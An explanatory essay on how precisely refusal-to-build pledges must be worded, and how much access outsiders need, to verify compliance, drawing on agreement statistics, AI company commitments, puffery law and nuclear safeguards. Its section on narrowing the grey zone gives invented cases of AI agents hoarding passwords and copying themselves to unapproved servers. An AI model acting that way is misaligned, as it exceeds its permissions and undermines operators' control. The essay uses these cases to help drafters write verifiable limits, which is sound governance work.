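# How Specific a Refusal-to-Build Pledge Must Be Before Outsiders Can Verify It

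## The parts of a refusal-to-build pledge

A refusal-to-build pledge is a public promise by a company, a state or a research community not to make, or help make, a stated thing, such as a weapon, a surveillance tool, a class of missile or a dangerous organism. Negative commitments like this are awkward to check because those who keep them can only point to the absence of the thing they promised not to make.

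Verification here means gathering evidence and judging from it whether the promiser has kept the pledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for anything that gives one party good reason for more confidence in another's compliance, including some measures that prevent a breach. Outsiders need verification, and an outsider is anyone who neither made the pledge nor works under its maker's control. Their check can fail in three ways. Readers may disagree about what the words forbid, they may agree on the words but have no way to see the relevant facts, or they may agree on the words and have the facts but find that nobody has the authority to settle a dispute.

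### Promises to act, laws and product policies

Many of the promises AI companies made in late 2026 were promises to act. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The developers that signed commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up ways of shutting models down. The declaration doesn't identify any system that the signers will not build. Neither does the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed at the White House in September, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Promises to act can have due dates. The White House task force expects the companies to have independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges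 from major frontier model developers*. After that date, anyone can ask who sits on the committees, but a refusal to build has no due date because the company must keep it indefinitely.

A law covers people who never promised anything, and it usually carries a penalty. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom distinguished rules, which include a penalty (an "or else"), from norms, which are the same kind of statement without one. The White House commitment is a norm. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Putting a ban into law does not guarantee that anyone will notice a breach, though. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the bans on particular uses of general-purpose AI are in binding law and about half of the bans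 have a stated detection mechanism.

A pledge can more easily become legally binding when a state makes it. The International Law Commission, in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), concluded that a state can bind itself legally by a public declaration, without a treaty. The standard example is France, which announced in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice treated the announcement as an obligation. But the Commission also concluded that a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific", and that the narrower reading applies when its scope is in doubt, so vague wording reduces a state's obligations.

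A product policy tells customers what they may do with something the company has already made. For instance, it may forbid them to use a chatbot to plan an attack. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* makes a related distinction between unacceptable uses of AI by people and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, and its contributors expect limits on use to work mostly through penalties after the event. A refusal to build applies earlier than limits on use or behaviour, when the maker decides whether there will be a product.

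### Three fields that use such pledges

Companies, arms negotiators and biologists have all written refusals, and people who argue for "red lines" in AI borrow from arms control and biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in principle, so managing them is not enough.

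Corporate AI pledges are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. Google's *AI Principles* of 2018 ruled out weapons among other applications, until the company dropped the list in February 2025. Human Rights Watch, in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, thought it unclear how far Google had followed the list, though employees could at least cite it when they objected to a project. A newer form of pledge is the frontier safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger safeguards, a delay or a halt. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen developers signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for such frameworks. Under these frameworks, the developer will go ahead unless a model turns out to be too dangerous.

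Some arms control treaties give inspectors a right of entry, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Others rely mainly on the parties watching each other from a distance. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, authorize "national technical means", which in practice are satellites and other remote sensors. Scher notes that these treaties also forbid each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

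Dual-use research policy deals with science that can serve both harmful and legitimate ends, such as an experiment that helps doctors understand a virus but could also help someone make a worse one. The framework for "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences goes back to the Fink Report, by a US National Research Council committee. Refusals in this field take several forms. A funder can decline to pay for a class of experiments, as the US government did in 2014 for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Scientists can declare a moratorium, as a group of biologists did in 1974 when they asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Research communities can also have norms that nobody signs. That makes it hard to identify who has made the promise, since a biologist who never agreed to a moratorium may feel free to ignore it.

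### "We will not build weapons"

Crawford and Ostrom's scheme, called the Institutional Grammar, is useful for breaking a pledge into parts. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023) explain in *The Institutional Grammar* that a statement directing behaviour can have six components: an actor, a word for how strongly it compels or restrains, an action, an object, a context, and an "or else". In their example, a regulation for wastewater plants, owners (actor) shall (compulsion) submit (action) a maintenance plan (object) within one year (context), or else a government department will suspend the plant's licence. They treat definitions as a second type of statement, such as one that defines "effluent" as water that flows out of a treatment process.

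"We will not build weapons" has an actor, a prohibition, an action and an object, but no context, penalty for breaking it or definitions. Checking the pledge requires a little more information than this grammar covers. An outsider needs to know who makes the promise, what act they refuse, what object and purpose the refusal covers, which qualifiers and exceptions apply, how long the promise lasts, and what evidence the promiser will show. The promiser can leave any of these unspecified.

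Because the pledge uses *we* without mentioning subsidiaries, a company can keep the promise as written while a subsidiary makes the weapons.

The act that the pledge rules out is *building*. A firm that writes guidance software and hands it to a missile maker could say it built no weapon. Adding "or help to build" would cover this case but leave unclear how much help counts. The World Economic Forum piece describes a similar problem with a proposed ban on AI systems advising on weapons of mass destruction. The ban was hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

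Another part of the pledge is the object, the thing the maker promises not to build. A rifle is clearly a weapon. A drone that finds people in the dark, which the maker sells to both mountain rescuers and infantry, is in the grey zone, the cases that a pledge's wording neither clearly forbids nor clearly allows. One can address such cases by adding a definition or a purpose clause, which bans a thing only when someone makes or uses it for a stated end. "We will not build drones for use in combat" allows the rescue drone, but it does not settle whether the purpose that counts is the maker's on the day of sale or the buyer's a year later.

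A qualifier is a word that narrows a ban, like "mass" in "mass surveillance" or "fully" in "fully autonomous weapons". A threshold, a number or level at which the ban begins to apply, also narrows it, usually with less room for argument. A pledge with neither may be less strict than it looks, because the promiser can claim exceptions afterwards, for instance by insisting that everyone understood missile defence to be a separate matter. Written qualifiers are weaker when nobody is assigned to apply them. In the Paris text on Government.nl, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration leaves open who judges what is appropriate.

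The words *will not* set no end date. Readers may take them to mean "never", but a company can delete the sentence next week and say it kept the promise while it stood. By contrast, under the International Law Commission's principles, a state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that created legal obligations. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

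Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. Specifying the evidence is harder for a refusal, because not building something produces no paperwork. One option is to restate the refusal as a claim about things an inspector can examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) does this for a promise to stop developing a risky model. If a company broke the promise, its new model would perform better than the old one and have a training record that looks suspicious, so the inspector checks for those two signs.

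With the parts filled in, an invented company's pledge might run like this:

> Until the end of 2035, Northfield Robotics and every company it controls will not, for any customer, design, make or sell any machine that can fire a projectile, or supply parts or software for one. Nail guns and line throwers for sea rescue are exempt. Each January an outside auditor with access to all contracts will publish a list of any that breach this pledge.

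This is an operationalized pledge, meaning it states what would count as a breach in terms that someone can observe or measure. It is also narrower than the original in at least one respect, because Northfield could, without breaching it, build a machine that injures people with an electric shock.

### Decidable and observable

A pledge is *decidable* if informed readers, given the same facts, reach the same verdict on compliance. It is *observable* if it concerns facts that outsiders can obtain with the access they have. These properties are easy to confuse, but a pledge can have either one without the other, as four invented pledges show.

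| | Observable | Not observable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decidable** | "We will not build a runway longer than 3,000 metres on the island." | "We will not train any AI model on the complete genome of the smallpox virus." |
| **Not decidable** | "We will not build warships of a destabilizing kind." | "Our laboratories will not carry out irresponsible experiments." |

Anyone can check the runway pledge by measuring a satellite image. The smallpox pledge is just as clear, and two people reading the company's training records would have little to disagree about, but the records are on a private server. Any passer-by can count the warships in harbour, but two admirals could look at the same ship and disagree about whether it is destabilizing. Outsiders cannot see the experiments covered by the laboratory pledge, and would not agree on whether they broke it even if they could.

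Outsiders may be unable to see whether a company has kept a promise, even when the promise has clear criteria. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. The eight commitments did not specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own public disclosures. One area they scored was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public documentation, not that the company's security was bad, and they accept that a company might have good reasons to keep such details private. These commitments were promises to act, and a company that has refrained from something has less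 to publish than one that has acted.

### Who the outsiders are

Whether a pledge is observable depends on who is looking. Journalists, academic researchers and campaigners mostly rely on products on sale, published documents, job advertisements and whatever a source inside the company tells them. Many professional assessors see little more. Most third-party assessments of AI developers rest on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

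An auditor can get more access, on terms the company agrees to. Brundage and colleagues describe audits done under private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and which can let the developer substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to be able to interview staff and to see governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Those figures would help a good deal in checking a promise not to train a certain model. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which nobody can yet achieve.

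Inspectors have a legal right to the access that auditors must get by contract. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. It also allows short-notice "challenge" inspections of any facility in any member state, which the state has no right to refuse, though Scher points out that no state has yet used this power. Domestic regulators sometimes go further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

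Intelligence services can investigate without anyone's consent, using satellite images, intercepted communications, financial records and informants. They are best at detecting projects that take up space. Scher expects AI research to be harder for them to find than past weapons programmes, since data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Courts, unlike journalists, can compel people to hand over documents, but only after someone brings a case, and it may be unclear who is entitled to sue over a promise that a company made to the whole world.

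Much of what outsiders learn comes from employees, and some governments pay for this information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests the programme as a model for exposing secret AI projects.

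## Specific enough for two readers to agree

One way to test whether a pledge is decidable is to have several people who didn't help write it apply it to the same cases, then count how often their verdicts match. This makes specificity measurable and can catch a pledge that sounds firm but that readers apply differently.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements by their obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far an agreement binds the parties in law. Precision means that the rules "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party to interpret the rules and settle disputes. An agreement can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under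 water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority.

Precision matters most when third parties have little authority to interpret a rule. A country with courts can use a vague standard such as "do not drive recklessly", because judges will work out over many cases what counts as reckless. Most international agreements have no such judge, and Abbott and colleagues observe that states usually end up interpreting the vague norms meant to govern them. Similarly, a company that makes a voluntary pledge is largely left to interpret it itself.

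Their scale of precision runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording that makes it "impossible to determine whether conduct complies". One of their examples of vague wording is the promise to "provide for high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement. They admit that it is hard to rank wordings except roughly. Counting readers' verdicts avoids this problem, because nobody has to grade the wording itself.

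### Testable promises in election research

Political scientists who study whether parties keep their election promises must first decide which sentences in a manifesto are promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, count a statement as a pledge if it commits the party to one specific action or outcome and a researcher could clearly tell whether it had occurred. A sentence that begins "we support" counts if it names something testable, but "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" doesn't, despite its firm wording, because no evidence would settle whether the party had done it.

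The published version of the paper, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. The 2016 manuscript describes two checks of whether the researchers applied their definitions consistently. In one, nine of them separately marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. They found 99 pledges in total, and the average agreement between two coders was 74%. This slightly understates agreement, because a statement marked by only one of the nine counted against every pair, including pairs in which neither coder had marked it.

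In the other check, seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. They had already excluded untestable statements. The specialist on each country had also given the others the evidence, so the 93% measures only how consistently the pledges could be judged from the same documents. An outsider working alone might never have found those documents. The high figure still suggests that the coders had more trouble agreeing on what a party had promised than on whether it had kept the promise.

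The election pledges most like a refusal to build are promises to leave things as they are. Thomson and colleagues counted 755 of these among 8,547 pledges by governing parties. The parties at least partly kept 89% of the 755, compared with 59% of all their pledges. The researchers had expected a high rate because large governments change policy slowly, so a party may keep such a promise without trying.

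Voters are less strict than researchers about what counts as a promise. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark. Participants treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. If a company's customers think the same way, the company gains little goodwill by making its pledge testable.

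### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of answers on which two readers agree overstates their real agreement, because readers who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Statisticians correct for this with a score called kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have.

Suppose two readers judge 20 product descriptions against the pledge "We will not build weapons", and each calls 10 of the products breaches. They agree on 14 of the 20, an agreement of 0.70. If they had picked at random, both would have said "breach" for about a quarter of the products and "no breach" for another quarter, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.50.

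(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The readers' agreement is 40% of the way from what guessing would produce to perfect agreement. The company now adds a definition of "weapon". Two new readers again call 10 products breaches each, and their verdicts match on 18 products.

(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The definition has doubled the score, although the raw percentage rose only from 70 to 90.

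The correction for chance matters even more when breaches are rare, as one hopes they are with a refusal to build. If each reader calls only 2 of the 20 products breaches, chance agreement is 0.82. Agreement on 18 products then gives a score of only 0.44, and the readers agree on only one breach.

There is no accepted cut-off for how high an agreement score must be. UCSB Research Data Services' guide *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels scores from 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and reserves "strong" for those above 0.81. Other researchers use more favorable labels for the same scores, so it is better to report the number than just a label.

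Long documents about how AI should behave often score in the lower range. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should respond, and asked them whether particular responses complied. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42, almost the same as for the undefined "weapons" in the example. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the document's principles. But the researchers built the test cases to set one value against another, so everyday cases would probably have produced more agreement.

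On some of the cases that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models tested failed the compliance check, whatever they had answered. When the researchers read these cases, they also found principles in the document that contradicted each other, which a definition won't fix. Abbott and colleagues call a set of rules precise only if the rules are also consistent with one another. A company would contradict itself in the same way if it promised in one clause never to build surveillance tools and in another to meet every lawful government request.

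Readers with a written rubric can agree more closely. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether 90 AI responses were examples of violations defined in a list, with two people judging each response. They agreed on 88.9% of the responses, for a kappa of 0.76. Because the task and material also differed, the rubric can't be credited with the whole gap between 0.42 and 0.76.

Disagreement of this kind can change how many breaches a company appears to have committed. *BMMS* (2026) had three AI judges score the same 40 responses by OpenAI's GPT-4o against the same hard limits, taken from the model's own specification. The study's main judge found violations in 14 responses (35%), a Google model in 9, and an OpenAI model in 17. The OpenAI judge was the strictest, so the disagreement wasn't due to a company's judge favoring its own product.

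Drafters can run a test like this before they publish. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how far a policy divides its readers. For each case, every reader says whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. A reader who says no to both is undecided and counts as half a reader who thinks the case is allowed. If *x* is the resulting share who think it is allowed, the score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly, and indecision raises it just as disagreement does. If 27 readers out of 30 say "allowed" and the other three say "prohibited", it is 0.36. The policy's overall score is the average across cases.

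In trials by Dong and colleagues, AI models wrote up to 60 cases per topic and played some 30 readers with different backgrounds. The simulated scores tracked those of real people reasonably well for university speech rules, the only area where the researchers compared the two. The researchers also wrote some policies that sounded decisive but divided readers. The scoring method identified these policies, but an AI model asked simply to rate each text for ambiguity did not. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same cases with the same readers. A company could therefore use the method to choose the clearer of two drafts, but not to certify that a pledge is clear.

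There is some evidence that this kind of clarity prevents disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal (2026) on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and sometimes disagree about whether an event happened. An AI model scored the contracts for clarity, and the scores predicted which ones traders would later dispute. If one disputed contract were compared with one undisputed contract, the disputed one would have the lower clarity score about three times in four. Dong and colleagues also looked in two large public discussions for a supposed benefit of vagueness, that more people will agree to a vague text, and didn't find it. However, members of the public voting on statements are in a different position from governments negotiating a treaty.

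### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, which nobody had tested in this way. On evidence up to the end of 2024, the companies averaged 53% across all 30 indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The researchers took the wording of each indicator from the commitments but had to decide for themselves what would satisfy it. One indicator, for instance, has companies "empowering trust and safety teams". A company met this if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Other researchers might have required a minimum headcount, or proof that the safety staff had once stopped a launch, and would have scored the companies differently.

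Even with yes-or-no indicators, the two researchers who did the initial scoring agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments. If each researcher answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be roughly 0.51. The whole team then settled the disputed scores by discussion, but that doesn't make the commitments any clearer to the next reader.

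Some of the scoring decisions could easily have gone the other way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, but got no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Companies did best on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because many of them make no models that generate either and so met the indicators automatically.

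The average of 17% for the security of model weights is uncertain, because the paper's results table gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is one of the 11 companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the table.

Because all these scores measure disclosure, a company that publishes a convincing description of its practices gets the point even if nobody has visited to check. The researchers also left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how often the companies kept their word.

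### Narrowing the grey zone

The commitments might have been easier to score if their drafters had argued over hard cases first. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a way to do this. Drafters set one boundary for behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another for behaviour that is definitely unacceptable. They then assign each case in between to one side or the other, until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

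The article contrasts "power-seeking" with "self-replication", where a system copies itself without human approval. People often want AI developers to rule out both. Invented cases show how the method works on a promise not to build a system that does either.

| | Clearly allowed | Grey zone | Clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power-seeking** | An AI agent uses the server its operator gave it. | The agent rents a second server, within its budget, to finish a job on time. | The agent collects passwords it has no use for and hides them for later. |
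| **Self-replication** | An engineer copies the model to a backup server. | An agent with permission to manage a website starts ten more copies of itself to handle the traffic. | A model copies itself to a server that nobody told it to use. |

The article suggests defining power-seeking as something like an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Under this definition, renting the second server might be a breach, and so might saving some useful notes, because both leave the agent better able to get things done. Most operators would want it to do both. Readers who disagreed about "power" will now disagree about "substantially", and they will also disagree about ordinary behaviour. The article also suggests clarifying the definition with a list of special cases. That would help with the cases on the list, but power comes in many forms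 (money, access, information, influence over people), so new cases would keep turning up.

The self-replication pledge is easier to make specific. The only question about the website agent is whether general permission to manage the site counts as approval to start copies. One more sentence in the pledge can settle that, for example by requiring a named person to approve each new copy or by setting a maximum number in advance. Two readers with the server logs should then reach the same verdict. But the logs are on the company's machines, so outsiders may still be unable to see whether the company kept the pledge.

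How the drafters define self-replication matters, though. The World Economic Forum piece defines it as creating copies. The OECD article's definition covers a system "copying or improving itself", and improvement has no obvious starting point. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts, where participants pointed out that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. Any limit on self-improvement would therefore fall somewhere along a continuous process and look arbitrary. A drafter who wants readers to agree would do better to put copying and improving in separate pledges, so that disputes about improving don't affect the pledge on copying.

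Participants at the same meeting struggled to define "material" in a proposed ban on AI systems with a material ability to manipulate people. One suggestion was to run controlled studies comparing what people can do alone, what they can do with an AI system's help, and what the system can do by itself. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold at which manipulation becomes material. Several participants also objected to waiting for measurements, because psychological harm is often slow and differs from person to person. They feared that if companies could insist on quantified evidence, nobody would ever act on the harm.

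The agreement score also depends on which cases the readers are given. Twenty cases from the outer columns of the table would give a kappa close to 1 for either promise, but the result would be worthless. Dong and colleagues want cases that are realistic but open to argument, which in practice come from the middle column. People who compare successive versions of frontier safety frameworks need to choose cases with the same care, because two coders will readily agree that deleting a paragraph weakened a text but may well disagree about whether changing an adjective did.

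### Vague promises in court

American courts apply a version of the testability rule when someone sues a company over a misleading statement. The court asks whether the statement was specific enough to be false. If it was too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to take as fact, the court calls it "puffery" and the company isn't liable for it.

In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), Pizza Hut sued over its rival's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury sided with Pizza Hut, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the verdict. The court held that the slogan by itself was puffery, since nobody can measure "better". But it found the slogan misleading when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, because there it implied a factual claim. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers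 bought. It wouldn't have needed that evidence if the claim had been literally false, so a specific false claim is easier to sue over than a misleading implication.

Hewlett-Packard's published standards of business conduct are closer to a corporate pledge. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken them. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued for securities fraud, arguing that the standards had misled investors. In 2017 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for the company. It regarded a code of ethics as aspirational, a description of how the company wants people to behave rather than a claim that everyone does. The judges also worried that the opposite rule would turn all corporate misconduct into securities fraud.

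An AI company that declares itself "committed to building AI responsibly" is fairly safe from a deception claim, whatever it builds. "We have never sold a model to an arms manufacturer" is riskier to publish, because a single contract would prove it false. Lawyers who review a draft pledge therefore have a reason to prefer the first sentence, even though it is harder for outsiders to verify.

A refusal to build is also hard to challenge in court because it is about the future. "We will not sell models to arms manufacturers" isn't false on the day the company says it, and breaking a promise later is not in itself fraud. The person suing generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, which is hard to do without internal emails. Statements about the present are easier to challenge. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, accused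 Snapchat of telling users that their messages would disappear even though recipients had several simple ways to save them, and Snapchat settled.

A company that wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to a refusal could add a dated statement of fact to its promise. Each January it would publish, for example, "We sold no models to arms manufacturers last year." If that were untrue, the company would have made a false statement about the past, and nobody would need to prove what it had intended when it made the pledge.

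Even then, few people could bring a case. The federal law that Pizza Hut used protects businesses that lose sales through false advertising. Securities law protects people who bought or sold the company's shares, and the Federal Trade Commission acts mainly on behalf of consumers. A campaign group that called off a boycott because of the pledge would probably have to persuade a business, an investor or the Commission to act.

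## What outsiders can observe and how much a clean record proves

A promise not to sell targeting software to any army is clear, but outsiders can't check it if the company keeps its contracts secret. They tend to rely on the company's record instead, reasoning that it has probably kept its word because nobody has caught it selling such software. The strength of that argument depends on how likely someone would have been to discover a sale if there had been one.

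### What a clean check is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has broken its pledge. An auditor finds no breach, using a check that detects half of all breaches and wrongly reports one at 5% of the companies that have kept their pledge.

Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 200 would have broken the promise, and the auditor would miss 100 of them. The other 800 would have kept it, and after 40 false alarms the auditor would clear 760. That makes 860 clean reports, 100 of them mistaken, so the chance that a cleared company has broken its promise is 100/860, or 11.6%. For any detection rate *d*, the chance of a breach after a clean check is

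0.2(1 − *d*) / [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8 × 0.95]

If the check finds only 10% of breaches, a clean result barely lowers the chance of a breach, from 20% to 19.1%.

Vague wording makes a clean result even weaker evidence of compliance. For example, an auditor might find a contract for software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, and the company might reply that this is a mapping product. If the company can successfully dispute 30% of the breaches the auditor finds, the effective detection rate drops from 50% to 35%, and a clean report leaves a 14.6% chance of a breach. The table gives this chance for three detection rates.

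| Share of breaches the auditor finds | Clear wording | Company argues away 30% of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 19.1% | 19.7% |

Clear wording helps most when outsiders are already likely to detect a violation. The loophole more than triples the remaining doubt at a 90% detection rate but barely changes it at 10%. A company that makes its pledge precise but keeps its records closed therefore gives outsiders very little extra assurance.

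Weak checks also make accusations less reliable. If the auditor finds half of all breaches, 71% of the alarms are real, but if it finds only a tenth, a third of them are real and most of the publicly accused companies are innocent.

All these figures depend on the outsider's initial estimate of 20%. A campaigner who started at 50% would still put the chance of a breach at 34% after the same clean check that lowered the first outsider's estimate to 11.6%. The two could disagree about the company even if both read the audit correctly.

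### Many weak checks

Outsiders can look more than once. If each check has a chance *p* of finding a breach, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* checks finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each check has a 10% chance of finding a breach, five checks find it 41% of the time and ten find it 65% of the time. It takes 22 checks to pass 90%. If each check has a 50% chance, four checks find it 94% of the time.

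False alarms add up in the same way. With a 5% false alarm rate, an innocent company would face at least one false alarm 40% of the time over ten checks and 68% of the time over 22. False alarms also limit what a run of clean results can prove. A guilty company passes each weak check 90% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time, so ten clean results only lower the chance of a breach from 20% to 12.7%. A single clean result from a check that finds half of all breaches lowers it slightly more. If auditors investigate every alarm until they have ruled out the false ones, ten clean results would lower the chance to 8%.

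Independent checks are hard to get. Ten researchers who read the same transparency report have in effect made one check, because all ten miss whatever the company left out. If a forbidden contract is in a subsidiary's files and nobody asks for those files, annual audits will miss it every year. A customs record or a tip from a former employee may be more useful than another audit, even if it is less thorough, because it could reveal a breach that all the audits would miss.

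### How nuclear inspectors define "no diversion"

Nuclear inspectors have put numbers on a similar promise. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting material from their power stations and laboratories. The standard inspection agreement aims for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. Because "timely" and "significant" are open to interpretation, the agency gave both words numerical values.

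A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somemight make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The deadline for timely detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency's goal has been to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. In planning inspections, it has treated a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

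Inspectors use these values to decide how much to check. Imagine a store of 100 sealed containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A thief could get a significant quantity by emptying eight of them. If inspectors open 25 containers at random, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one empty, compared with 22% if they open three. They couldn't do this calculation without the 8 kg threshold, because taking a single gram would also break the promise, and no feasible inspection would catch that. A thief could also take 80 g from every container, so inspectors have to weigh and measure the contents of some of the containers they open.

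The agency's thresholds may be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could use less. If so, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the threshold.

Counting containers also covers only the material a state has declared. A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found it all in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the site the inspectors were visiting. Its declaration was correct about the material it listed but far from complete.

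The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency has finished a wider evaluation, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. For most other states, it reports only on declared material.

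Company audits have the same weakness. An auditor who reads a quarter of the contracts in a company's archive has a calculable chance of finding a forbidden one, but no chance of finding one the company kept elsewhere. A pledge that promises an audit should therefore specify who decides which files the auditor sees.

### Inspections that reveal too much

More access would raise the detection rate. Refusing it looks suspicious, but a state that intends to keep its promise may also turn inspectors away. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn about permitted ones, and about how well the state could defend itself.

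In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches for it. The watching state offers better terms in their other disputes as long as it sees no arming. Leaving aside the discount that both put on the future, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects the programme if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, and the cheat loses it when the programme is discovered. *G* is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is what the programme costs.

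With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the watcher needs a detection rate of at least 44% if a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 76% if the chance is 15%. States that can build a weapon quickly therefore need closer watching. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

They also identify a maximum level of openness, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons of its own, than to keep the bargain. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection suits both sides and they make no deal. Without this danger, some deal would always be possible in the model, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. The model also leaves out false alarms, which in practice give an honest state one more reason to be wary of inspectors.

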